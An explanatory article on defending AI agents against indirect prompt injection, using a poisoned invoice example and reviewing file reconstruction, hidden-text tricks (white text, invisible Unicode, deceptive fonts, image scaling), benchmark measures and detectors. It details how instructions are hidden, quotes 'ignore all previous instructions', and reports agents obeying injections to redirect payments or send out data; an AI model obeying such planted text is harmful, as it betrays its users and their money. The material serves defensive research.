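# Sanitising untrusted inputs before an AI agent acts on them: file reconstruction, hidden-text detection and instruction filtering

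## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are programs that read email, open web pages, search files or make payments. Much of what the tools return is untrusted content, meaning an outsider could have written or altered it. Anyone who sends an email or submits an invoice can add an instruction for the agent to do something its user never asked for. Sanitising means cleaning this content before the agent acts on it. A developer can rebuild a file using only its permitted parts, look for text that a person could not see, or remove passages that read as instructions.

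The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was the person typing into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who never interacts with the system directly but plants instructions in content the system will later read. They named this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when they were invisible to the user.

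### How a stranger's words reach the planner

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The application sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model cannot run the tools itself, so it returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the application runs the tool, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The application then sends the model a new message containing the original request, the model's reply and the tool's result. The model reads all of it and either requests another tool or finishes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short programming job that takes four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and tests again in the third, and reports in the fourth.

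The part of an agent that decides which tool to call next is its planner. In simple agents the planner is the language model itself, but *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), also describes designs that put a separate component in front of the model. In both designs, the planner uses the result of each step to decide the next one. Anthropic's interface places the tool's result inside a user message, in a block labelled as a result. After one turn of the loop, the user's request and the supplier's invoice are therefore both in the context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

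Developers try to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the company's models to follow a chain of command, and the usual ranking puts the system's designer above the user and treats tool results as information, not commands. But a model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass a value so that the database engine can never execute it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

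Experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest that role labels may have little effect on how a model represents the source of a text. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activations which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the activations. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

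Agents are more likely to obey an injected command when they confuse it with user text. Ye and colleagues put one command, to send away a secret file, into 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts on an agent whose job was to summarise a web page. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts when the command looked least like user text to the probe, rising to 70% when it looked most like user text. The probes cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles more clearly. In a separate test, most models followed a standard injected command in at most 2% of attempts, but success rose to between 56 and 70% when the attackers added forged reasoning in the model's own style.

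### One invoice in three versions

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A supplier sends an invoice as a PDF, and an agent with access to the company's bank account reads it to pay it.

Version A contains a macro, a small program stored in the document (in a PDF, usually a piece of JavaScript) that runs when software opens the file. It targets the computer and can work even if the language model never reads it. It is not strictly a prompt injection, but it belongs here because it is the older danger and because people can easily mistake removing active code from a file for removing instructions.

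Version B contains a line of white text on the white page, telling the assistant to pay a different account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, describes a nearly identical case, in which a hidden instruction makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. The firm processes too many invoices for employees to check each one. This case is hypothetical, but such files are easy to produce in bulk. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) copies harmless PDFs and adds hidden text to every page of the copies. The text may lie beyond the page's edge, or be tiny, white, low in contrast or set in a mode that draws nothing. The page still looks harmless, but a program that extracts its text also extracts the instruction.

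The attack in Version C is fully visible. A polite line above the total says that the supplier's bank details have changed and gives a new account number, which belongs to a thief. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a note on an invoice is meant to redirect a banking assistant's payment from the legitimate vendor to someone else. Plain wording can be surprisingly effective. Human attackers in *Render Before Reading* (2026) repeatedly used a believable invoice with their request at the bottom, without role-play or any claim to special authority. On one task, this worked against all four targeted models when they received the invoice as text, and against three when they received it as an image. It also worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, against which more elaborate appeals to authority often failed in the examples the researchers inspected.

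Unlike those invoices, version C contains no order, only a false statement. A model that perfectly separated user instructions from tool output would still go wrong, because the user has asked it to take the account number from the invoice. An honest supplier that has changed banks may also send the same sentence, so a filter that sees only the text must either pass both notices or remove both. Telling them apart takes information from outside the document, such as the account number the company has on file.

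### Carrier and concealment

Versions B and C use partly the same disguise, and McHugh's (2026) terms help describe how they differ. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* breaks an attack into seven components, much as malware analysts break down an exploit. The two that matter most for sanitising are the carrier, which is the ordinary-looking file, page or message that transports the instruction, and concealment, which is whatever hides or disguises the instruction inside it. In McHugh's example of white text in a résumé, the résumé is the carrier and the white-on-white rendering is the concealment.

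A document carrying hidden instructions has to look normal to a person glancing at it, be relevant enough for the system to fetch, lead the model to process it as harmless and use up the reviewer's attention. An invoice easily does all four, since an agent that pays bills has to open every one. White text and one-pixel type hide the instructions from people, misspellings and encodings are meant to get them past filters, and careful paraphrase can keep the model from rejecting them.

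McHugh lists a carrier as a usual requirement of an indirect attack on an agent, and concealment as optional. Version C is an indirect attack without concealment. Its payload, which McHugh defines as the objective the attacker wants carried out, is a payment. The agent already has permission to make payments, so the attacker does not need to overcome a refusal by the model. McHugh's scheme is descriptive and does not predict success rates, but it shows that even a thorough search for hidden text will miss an attack that uses no concealment.

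### Where each kind of cleaning sits

The invoice goes through three steps before the planner sees it. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) comes first because it works on the file itself. It builds a new copy from only the parts that a policy allows, without judging whether the original was malicious. Carrier detection then checks the page for places and tricks that can hide an instruction from people. This has to happen before or during text extraction, because plain extracted text no longer records which words were white. Finally, the instruction filter reads the extracted text, looks for passages addressed to the agent, and blocks, cuts or rewrites them.

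| Step | What it examines | Version A (macro) | Version B (white text) | Version C (visible notice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content disarm and reconstruction | The file's structure | Meant to remove it | Removes it only if the policy excludes such text | Outside its purpose |
| Carrier detection | What a person sees against what a program extracts | Outside its purpose | Meant to find it | Nothing hidden to find |
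| Instruction filter | The extracted text | Usually never sees it | Meant to catch the order | Catches it only if it treats new bank details as suspect |

Here, "prompt-carrier detection", or carrier detection for short, means any check of a file or page for ways of hiding an instruction from people. The term is not established. McHugh took "carrier" from malware vocabulary and notes that it had no earlier meaning specific to language models. "Concealment detection" would be more precise, because the carrier itself may be an ordinary document such as an invoice.

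An instruction filter naturally belongs between the tool and the model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put theirs there, filtering every tool result and passing only the cleaned version to the agent. Developers can do this when their own application runs the tools. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers and usually feeds the result to the model before the developer's application receives anything, so the developer can't filter it first.

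Besides filtering inputs, a system may limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to confirm every new payee. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes filters as heuristic and treats them as one defence among several. A filter helps somewhat because the attacker must fool two systems instead of one, but it cannot guarantee that no attack gets through.

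### AgentDojo and the measures

Most later tests of filters build on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office in which researchers can safely attack an agent. It has four environments: a workspace with email, calendar and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

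Researchers pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs. In the first version, the four environments together had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the injected text sits where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

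Four measures recur in this literature. Clean utility is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. Attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A false positive is a piece of harmless content that a filter flags or removes.

The three measures have different denominators. In the bank, clean utility is measured on 16 tasks, so one failure lowers it by more than six percentage points, while the two attack measures use 144 pairs. Definitions also vary slightly between papers. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved under attack only if the attack had no side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of training against injections, notes that the measures are not mutually exclusive. Under a looser definition, an agent that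 pays the supplier and then the thief counts as a success on both attack measures.

These numbers have to be read together, because a filter that deleted every invoice would bring the attack success rate to zero but leave the agent unable to process any. The detector that comes with AgentDojo, which stops the agent whenever it flags a tool result, has a milder form of this problem. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, it cut attack success against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 58% to 8%, but also cut clean utility from 83% to 41%. Debenedetti and colleagues had already attributed such losses to the detector's false positives.

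An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones were often easier to attack, probably because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The rate also depends on the wording of the attack. Against GPT-4o, an injection that addressed the user by the wrong name succeeded in 23% of cases, compared with 46% for one that used no name. Many studies run AgentDojo with a fixed attack, a text written in advance and used unchanged against every defence, and their results hold for that text. An adaptive attacker, who changes the injection in response to how the defended agent behaves, is a harder test. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add such attacks.

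The environment has grown since 2024, and version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs. All of the growth is in the workspace, which now has 560. The bank still has 144, so its share of an overall average has fallen from 23% to 15%. The banking score is worth looking up separately for anyone interested in invoices.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the scoring. Some injections overwrite content that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it resisted the injection. Some checks are too rigid. For example, a task that requires one message to a colleague counts as failed if the agent sends two, even when one of them is right. Fixing these faults raised an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, so part of the damage that earlier papers attributed to injections came from the test itself.

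Existing benchmarks have another weakness that matters for version C. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that their tasks typically let the agent work out its actions from the user's request alone. Paying a bill is different because the payee and the amount are in the document, so a filter cannot remove everything that tells the reader what to do. Only 7 of the 41 defences in the survey took such situations into account. AgentDojo's bill is also a plain text file, with no macro to remove and no white text to find, so AgentDojo scores apply only to instruction filters. Evidence on rebuilding files and detecting hidden text has to come from other tests.

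## Rebuilding files, and what tests against malware show

Content disarm and reconstruction is much older than AI agents. According to the security company Forcepoint, defence systems used it against malware. A network that holds secrets still has to take in documents from outside, and one malicious document could compromise it. The NCSC's guidance *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats such transfers as a risk that no single appliance between two networks can eliminate and that has to be managed along the whole data flow.

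Antivirus software compares a file with the signatures of known malware, or runs it through a trained classifier, and lets it pass if nothing matches. Belkind, Dubin and Dvir (2023), in *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction*, cite a 2021 comparison in which the best product detected 96.3% of malware, which they consider insufficient. CDR does not need to recognise malware, so it can remove a previously unseen exploit if the exploit sits in a part of the file that the policy excludes. If the policy excludes macros, CDR removes legitimate ones too.

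### Taking a file apart

The program first has to identify the file's format. The sender chooses the extension, so the program instead reads the header, the opening bytes that identify a format. The header can also mislead, because some files, called polyglots, are valid in two or more formats at once. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied these files in *Where the Polyglots Are*. They recount a scenario in which an attacker prepares a request for a bank transfer that opens as a PDF, but also as a TIFF image showing a much larger amount. The victim reads the PDF and signs it digitally. The attacker then changes only the file's extension, and the bank's computer opens the file as the image. The signature remains valid because the file's bytes have not changed.

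Next, a parser splits the file into its components. In a PDF these include text, fonts and images, and sometimes JavaScript, attached files or launch actions. A launch action runs a command on the computer once the user confirms it (decalage.info). If the file is an archive, the program unpacks it and processes every file inside the same way. It needs a cap on the memory and disk space it uses, because attackers can build archives that exhaust both. The parser cannot read encrypted files. Under the rules in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), organisations decrypt them for checking and block any file they cannot inspect.

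The program then compares each component with the policy, which is usually a list of what may pass. A policy for invoices might admit text, images and fonts, and exclude scripts, attachments and document properties. The program drops the excluded components or converts them to a harmless form, and writes the rest into a new file with a new structure. Rebuilding the file removes anything the parser overlooked, such as data after the end of an image, which the simpler method of deleting the bad parts from the old file would leave behind. A US federal security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(24) Internal Normalized Format*, calls for the same procedure of parsing data into an internal format and regenerating it to specification.

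Finally, a checker confirms that the new file conforms to its format. *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, from the vendor Glasswall, describes a design based on the NCSC's "transform and verify" principle, in which software rebuilds the file and a separate programmable chip verifies the result. The separation is useful because the rebuilding software has to read hostile input and may have flaws. For the same reason, Koch and colleagues advise running their own rebuilding tool in an isolated environment.

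Rebuilding a signed document invalidates its digital signature, because the signature covers the exact bytes of the original file. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), guidance from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, calls for filters to verify a signature before letting content through. With CDR, that check has to happen before the rebuild.

### What each level gives up

Vendors distinguish three levels of CDR, which Votiro's *A Complete Guide to Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* numbers as types. Flattening converts the original into a static format, typically a PDF. A flattened spreadsheet is still readable but no longer calculates anything. Stripping keeps the file type but removes active content such as macros and scripts, so a Word document loses any functions that relied on macros. The third and most ambitious level rebuilds the file with its functions intact and removes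 only malicious code.

A strict policy can remove all macros without examining any. If a policy lets some macros stay, the product has to tell good ones from bad ones, which brings back part of the recognition problem that CDR was supposed to avoid.

Official guidance prefers the cruder method of converting a file to another format. The GCSB considers this more secure than sanitisation, by which it means removing or altering active content, and recommends sanitisation where conversion is unsuitable. Its examples include turning Word documents into PDFs, presentations into a series of images, and PDFs into plain text. The Australian Signals Directorate gives nearly the same examples. Conversion can lose a file's layout, but that may matter little to a person who only needs to read an invoice.

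### Tests by researchers

Few researchers had measured how well CDR works before Ran Dubin of Ariel University in Israel published a series of systems for individual file formats. Each format needs its own system because each has its own structure and places to hide code. Dubin's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) covers Rich Text Format, a common word-processor format. It measures the share of attacks the system prevents and the visual quality of the rebuilt file. According to Belkind and colleagues, the system prevented every attack in the test, and its output closely resembled the originals.

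Dubin's system for PDFs rebuilt 90% of the malicious files and quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had abnormal structures. None of the quarantined files reached a user, but an accounts department would still have to deal by hand with any such invoice from an honest supplier.

Dubin's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) reports more modest results for older Microsoft Office files. Its system disarmed "most of the threats" while keeping files functional. Some attacks exploit a flaw in the program that opens the document, so the document may contain nothing that a general policy would exclude. For these attacks, the system automatically converts malware-detection rules into removal rules. This lets defenders respond quickly to a newly published attack, but someone has to discover the attack first.

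Belkind and colleagues, who studied images, give the fullest account of how such a system works. Their system copied only the colour values of each JPEG into a new image, shrank that image to 97% of its size and enlarged it again, blurred and sharpened it, and converted it to PNG and back. Of 1,805 malicious JPEGs, the system processed 1,592 (88.2%) and rejected the rest as corrupt. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, found no malware in any of the processed images.

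The researchers also ran each step alone on the malicious files. Resizing and filtering removed none of the malware, because it was stored outside the pixels, in places such as the file's header. Converting the format removed all of it, because the conversion creates a new file from the pixels alone. The rebuilt images scored 0.963 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

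The result is limited because the test relied on antivirus engines to detect malware. It is good evidence that whatever the engines had recognised in these files is gone, but an exploit they could not recognise would look clean both before and after CDR. Belkind and colleagues' own argument for CDR is that antivirus software misses some threats.

They ran a second experiment on messages hidden in the pixels of more than 3,000 harmless images. The complete system destroyed the messages from all three hiding tools they used. They then wrote a new tool to defeat the resizing step by spreading each piece of the message over an eight-by-eight block of pixels. The message survived resizing every time, but the other steps still destroyed it. This matters for agents because large features, including printed sentences, survive mild changes to an image, so a system designed to keep pictures looking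 the same will keep the text legible.

Koch and colleagues tested a simpler image sanitiser, ImSan, on polyglots. They had found 30 real polyglot files and 15 attacks that used them. They also cite an earlier test in which four commercial security tools missed all 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG and a Java program. ImSan opens the image with an ordinary image library and saves the picture to a new file without metadata. It disarmed all 392 polyglots in a random sample, which the researchers verified by inspecting each new file's contents. Their hand-written detection rules for image polyglots found only 82%.

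Inspecting the files avoids depending on antivirus engines. However, Koch and colleagues built the test polyglots from harmless files, imitating methods that attackers had used. They did not try to get around ImSan, and they left commercial CDR products for later work.

### CISA's email pilots

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried commercial products on email attachments. Its officials Olga Livingston and Thomas Ruoff presented the research at the 2023 RSA Conference, a security industry event (CISA, 2023). TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023) reports two pilots. The first, in 2019, covered more than 28,000 files and reduced "risk content" by 93%. The second, in 2021, used email from university students and employees. Scanners found signs of risk in 6% of the students' files and 7.9% of the employees' files. Three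 CDR products then processed the files in series, each cleaning the previous one's output, and reduced risk content by 98%.

That figure depends heavily on how one measures risk. In *Insights from CISA's Study on CDR*, Eric Avigdor, an executive at the CDR vendor Votiro, attributes the 98% to static analysis, which examines a file without opening it. He reports that dynamic analysis, which opens the file in a sealed test environment and watches its behaviour, showed a reduction of only 52 to 74%, depending on the file type. Sasa Software, another vendor, also attributes the 98% to static analysis in *New study from CISA*.

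Static scanners probably flag many of the same components that CDR removes by design, so a large fall in their score is unsurprising. Dynamic analysis is closer to what would happen on a user's computer, and by that measure between a quarter and a half of the risk remained. Some of this may be false alarms, since a sandbox can flag unusual but harmless behaviour, and the reported percentages do not separate false alarms from real threats.

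Ruoff said the products worked much better in series than alone. Avigdor doubts that three were needed and argues that one mature product should be enough to produce a safe file, though Votiro has an interest in selling that product. Avigdor also points out that CISA ran the emails from a stored mailbox and used only common attachment types, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the products would perform under a constant load of live mail.

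### Laboratory tests of one product

Three independent laboratories have tested Deep CDR, a product from the security company OPSWAT. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes targeted attacks in which testers hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives. SecureIQLab hid threats in nested and archived files, and OPSWAT reports that the product received a 100% rating. In the most recent test, by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, OPSWAT (2026) reports that the product passed all of more than 300 cases in about 50 file formats, with no partial credit. AV-Comparatives also checked whether the rebuilt files stayed usable, and they kept their layout, tables and formulas, according to OPSWAT's *Deep CDR™ Technology Stops 100% of Threats. See for Yourself*.

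These results are good evidence that a well-configured product removes the kinds of malware that laboratories test. They don't measure other companies' products. The 300 cases were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. OPSWAT's announcement also limits the perfect score to "the tested configuration", so a customer who relaxes the policy to keep macros may get a different result.

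### The three invoices after rebuilding

CDR was made for cases like version A, which contains a macro. The order in white type and the false notice about bank details in versions B and C are ordinary text, and an invoice without text would be useless. Sasa Software's *Weaponized PDFs* says that the company's product rebuilds a PDF from its safe elements, which it lists as text, images and fonts.

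| Treatment | Version A (macro) | Version B (white text) | Version C (visible notice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening to page images | Removed | White text on a white page disappears | Stays |
| Flattening to plain text | Removed | Stays, and loses its white colour | Stays |
| Stripping active content | Removed | Stays | Stays |
| Rebuilding with functions kept | Removed if the product recognises it as harmful | Stays unless the policy excludes such text | Stays |

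The outcomes in the table follow from how each treatment works, not from tests. Both government agencies list conversion to plain text as a way to make a PDF safe, and it works very well against malware because plain text cannot run. But it also gives an agent the attacker's instruction in an easily readable form, without the text colour that would have exposed it. The GCSB explains that conversion works by "separating the presentation format from the data". An injected instruction survives this separation because it is part of the data, while malware depends on the format. Conversion to images avoids this problem, but a model that reads images can still read whatever is visible in them.

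CDR does remove some of the places where an attacker can hide instructions. Belkind and colleagues mention a malicious JPEG that carried code in the metadata fields for the artist and the image description. An attacker could put an instruction for an agent in the same fields, and if the agent's software reads metadata, stripping it would stop the attack. Removing attached files that a policy excludes would also remove any instructions in them. The benefit depends on where the attacker puts the instruction, and an attacker who knows the policy will put it in the body of the document.

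Content validation, another idea in the official guidance, transfers better. The GCSB describes it as checking that a numeric field holds only numbers, that text stays within a set length and that a structured document matches a strict template. Suppose the supplier sends the invoice as structured data, and the agent receives only a payee, an account number and an amount. An account field that accepts only digits cannot hold the order in version B. Version C still gets through, because the thief's account number is valid.

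CDR is even less useful for much of what agents read. The body of an email or a chat message is already plain text, so CDR has little to remove. Belkind and colleagues consider CDR unsuitable for scripts and other code files, since removing the potentially dangerous parts would break the program. CDR therefore gives little protection to an agent that reads a stranger's source code.

### A missing test

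In all the tests above, the researchers and laboratories checked whether malicious code had been removed, and some also checked whether the file still looked right. None of them gave the rebuilt file to a language model to see what it would do. A PDF with an instruction in white text may pass a malware scan even before CDR, because, as SecurityWeek notes, hidden prompts have no fingerprint of the kind that antivirus products detect. A product could therefore score 100% in all these tests and leave an agent's attack success rate unchanged.

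No one appears to have independently tested a CDR product against prompt injection. The AV-Comparatives test included "AI assisted malicious content", which could be mistaken for prompt injection. OPSWAT uses similar wording for threats that attackers created or adapted with AI, and its announcement doesn't mention instructions aimed at an agent.

To claim protection against prompt injection, a vendor would need a different experiment. Testers would give the same agent the original files and the rebuilt ones, then compare attack success rates and utility. They would also need to report results separately for each part of the file where instructions were hidden, because almost any CDR product would look excellent if most of the test files carried them in metadata, and could look useless if most carried them in the body text.

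## Finding and removing text that people cannot see

A person who opens an invoice sees the rendered page. An agent usually receives text that a program called an extractor has pulled from the file, and this text can include words that are invisible on the page. Keuper (2025) tested this in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, after reports that authors were hiding requests for favourable reviews in their papers. Keuper put an instruction above a manuscript's title in black, in white and in tiny type, and checked what each tool extracted. ChatGPT, the software library PyMuPDF and the document reader Mistral OCR all returned the white and tiny text when given the PDF. Google's Gemini website returned neither, nor did Mistral OCR when given an image of the page. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads letters from an image, so it cannot detect white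 letters on a white page.

An instruction that gets through can determine a model's verdict. In a second experiment, Keuper placed an instruction before the extracted text of each of 1,000 papers and asked ten models for reviews. GPT-5 mini rated 54% of the papers acceptable without the instruction, all of them when the instruction requested high scores, and none when it requested low ones. DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hardly reacted, but more than half of their ratings did not fit the required scale, so they may be poor at following instructions of any kind.

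In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The text extractor dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's alternative text (the description that screen readers speak aloud). The other four reached the model as ordinary text. Three of these were invisible on the page (in an undisplayed block, in white text and in a one-pixel element), and the fourth was a visible note. Saxton asked the agent about the bins in three ways, and each time it answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. This was one person's demonstration on a home system, so it can't show how common the problem is.

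### Hiding places and matching checks

Page styling offers the most ways to hide text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes text that matches its background, is tiny or transparent, lies outside the page or sits underneath an image. A PDF can also contain layers that are switched off, and a web page can contain elements that its style sheet hides. A sanitiser can check for such text by working out what a viewer would display and removing the rest. For a web page, it has to apply the style sheet, which simple extractors do not do.

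Extractors also differ in what text they return. Murray found that the common tool pdftotext skips switched-off layers and text beyond the outer page boundary, while ChatGPT read both. A developer who checks a file with one extractor and feeds the agent with another may miss a hidden instruction that the agent reads. The check has to use the agent's own extractor, or one that returns at least as much text.

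Comments, metadata and alternative text are easier to handle because they sit in separate fields that a program can leave out. Saxton's extractor left out two of them by default, but some extractors don't. *CrackedPDFs*, the collection of PDFs with hidden instructions, cites a study in which HTML comments disappeared from the displayed page but stayed in the raw text that a model received. The health-journal screening design in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) clears the author, company and comment fields of every manuscript. This does little harm if the agent doesn't need those fields. Alternative text is harder to leave out, since it may be the only description of an image that the agent gets.

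#### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that are invisible on screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that were invisible in all three, though other programs may display some of them. An attacker can use these characters to hide a message inside an ordinary sentence. In one scheme, two zero-width characters stand for 0 and 1, so each hidden letter takes eight characters. Another scheme uses Unicode "tags", which are invisible counterparts to the basic letters and digits.

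*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested both schemes on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Across 8,308 graded outputs, the models answered trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or hints, they followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code, they still followed it in only 0 to 11% of cases. When the system prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible combinations of model and scheme reached 98 to 100%.

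Someone who writes an invoice cannot write to the system prompt, so the low figures apply to a simple attack. Graves did not test documents that carry their own decoding rules. The results also depended strongly on the scheme. With code and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in zero-width characters but almost none in tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tags. A filter that covers only one scheme could therefore protect one company's model but not another's.

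The matching check is character normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before any other processing. Unicode's own normalisation merges different encodings of the same letter but leaves zero-width characters in place, so a further step must delete them. That step needs a long list of characters because text can be hidden with several families of them. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) used another family, 256 "variation selectors" that normally adjust the look of the preceding character and that models still process.

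Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Graves notes that Indic scripts and many emoji rely on zero-width joiners, and recommends removing the tags and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters instead. Boos's design deletes four zero-width characters, including the joiner, wherever they occur. This may be acceptable for a journal in English, but it could garble a supplier's name written in Hindi on an invoice.

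#### Deceptive fonts

A font contains a table that links each character's code to the shape drawn on the page. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, altered this table so that, for example, the code for "3" draws the letter "a". A text extractor returns the codes, so its output differs from what a person sees. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used the same method to test AI reviewers of scientific papers, with instructions that appeared on the page as copyright notices.

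Xiong and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to read such files. Hidden requests to redirect the answer towards a company's slogan succeeded in 70% of cases in PDFs and 47% in web pages. For requests to change a political perspective, the rates were 63% and 20%. The text has a normal size, colour and position, and its characters are ordinary letters, so styling checks and normalisation will miss it. To detect it, the program has to compare the character codes with the shapes displayed.

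The same trick would be especially dangerous on an invoice. An employee could see the supplier's real account number while the agent extracts the thief's, and the invoice would need no sentence resembling an instruction.

#### Images

An attacker can also put the instruction in a picture, such as a logo or a screenshot. Text extraction misses it, but a model that accepts images can read it. A program can run OCR on the picture and send the result through the same filters as other text. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) combines OCR with image metadata checks and reports that this system detected 94% of attacks, against 52% for a keyword filter. The paper gives few details about the test attacks, so this is weak evidence.

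Text in pictures is a threat even to recent models. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that earlier image attacks succeeded in at most 18% of cases against commercial models. Their own attack, which adapts to the model's answers, triggered harmful tool calls in at least 47% of cases on each commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Many systems shrink large images before a model receives them. Each pixel of the small copy is a weighted mixture of several original pixels, so an attacker can adjust the pixels with the most weight to make text appear only in the small copy. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used this to make Google's command-line assistant, which was set to approve every action automatically, send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The company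 recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing the user what the model receives whenever a program does alter an image.

The attack works better the more the image is shrunk. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) shrank images of 512 by 512 pixels and counted a success when a model could read the instruction in the small copy but not in the original. Across four commercial models, this happened in 59% of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, 18% at 128 by 128 and less than 6% at 336 by 336. A model that reads an instruction may still not obey it, and only about 4% of the images changed what a web agent did. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87 to 91%, perhaps partly because it adjusted each image in response to the model's replies, while Zhao and colleagues fixed their images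 in advance.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, that checks whether an image gives consistent results at several sizes. It reduced attack success from 61% to 24%, and from 43% to 15% when the attackers had one round to adapt to it. It rejected none of the matching harmless images.

### Comparing extracted text with the page

Separate checks for each way of hiding text miss any method the developer hasn't anticipated. Murray's PhantomLint avoids this by checking only whether the extracted words are also visible on the page, regardless of how an attacker may have hidden them. It would work as follows on version B, the invoice with an order in white type.

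The program first splits the invoice into blocks of text, one of which is the white line. It compares the meaning of each block with a list of suspicious phrases. For each block that matches, it renders the smallest rectangle of the page that contains the block as an image and runs OCR on it. For the white line, the image is blank and OCR returns nothing. The program then lists the extracted words that are missing from the OCR result, which here are the whole order, and reports the part that is both suspicious and missing. If the order had been in black, OCR would have returned the same words and the program would have reported nothing.

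OCR can read text that people cannot see. Murray's OCR software could read letters one shade away from white on a white background, so hidden text would have counted as visible. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

PhantomLint's weak point is its phrase list, whose ten default entries concern favourable reviews, job applications and orders to ignore earlier instructions. An order to pay a different account does not closely resemble any of them, so PhantomLint might never compare the white line with the page. A developer could add phrases about payments, or compare every block and accept more false alarms from OCR errors. PhantomLint also ignores numbers when it checks for missing words, so it would not report an account number that a deceptive font had changed.

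#### Measured error rates

PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made to cover the different hiding methods. It also found all 113 hidden instructions in a collection of real documents, mostly CVs and scientific preprints, and correctly ignored six documents with visible instructions. The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found many of them by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. Documents with unusual wording therefore had little chance of entering the test.

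To measure false positives, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It wrongly flagged three, or about 0.09%, because OCR had misread foreign letters or very small print. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

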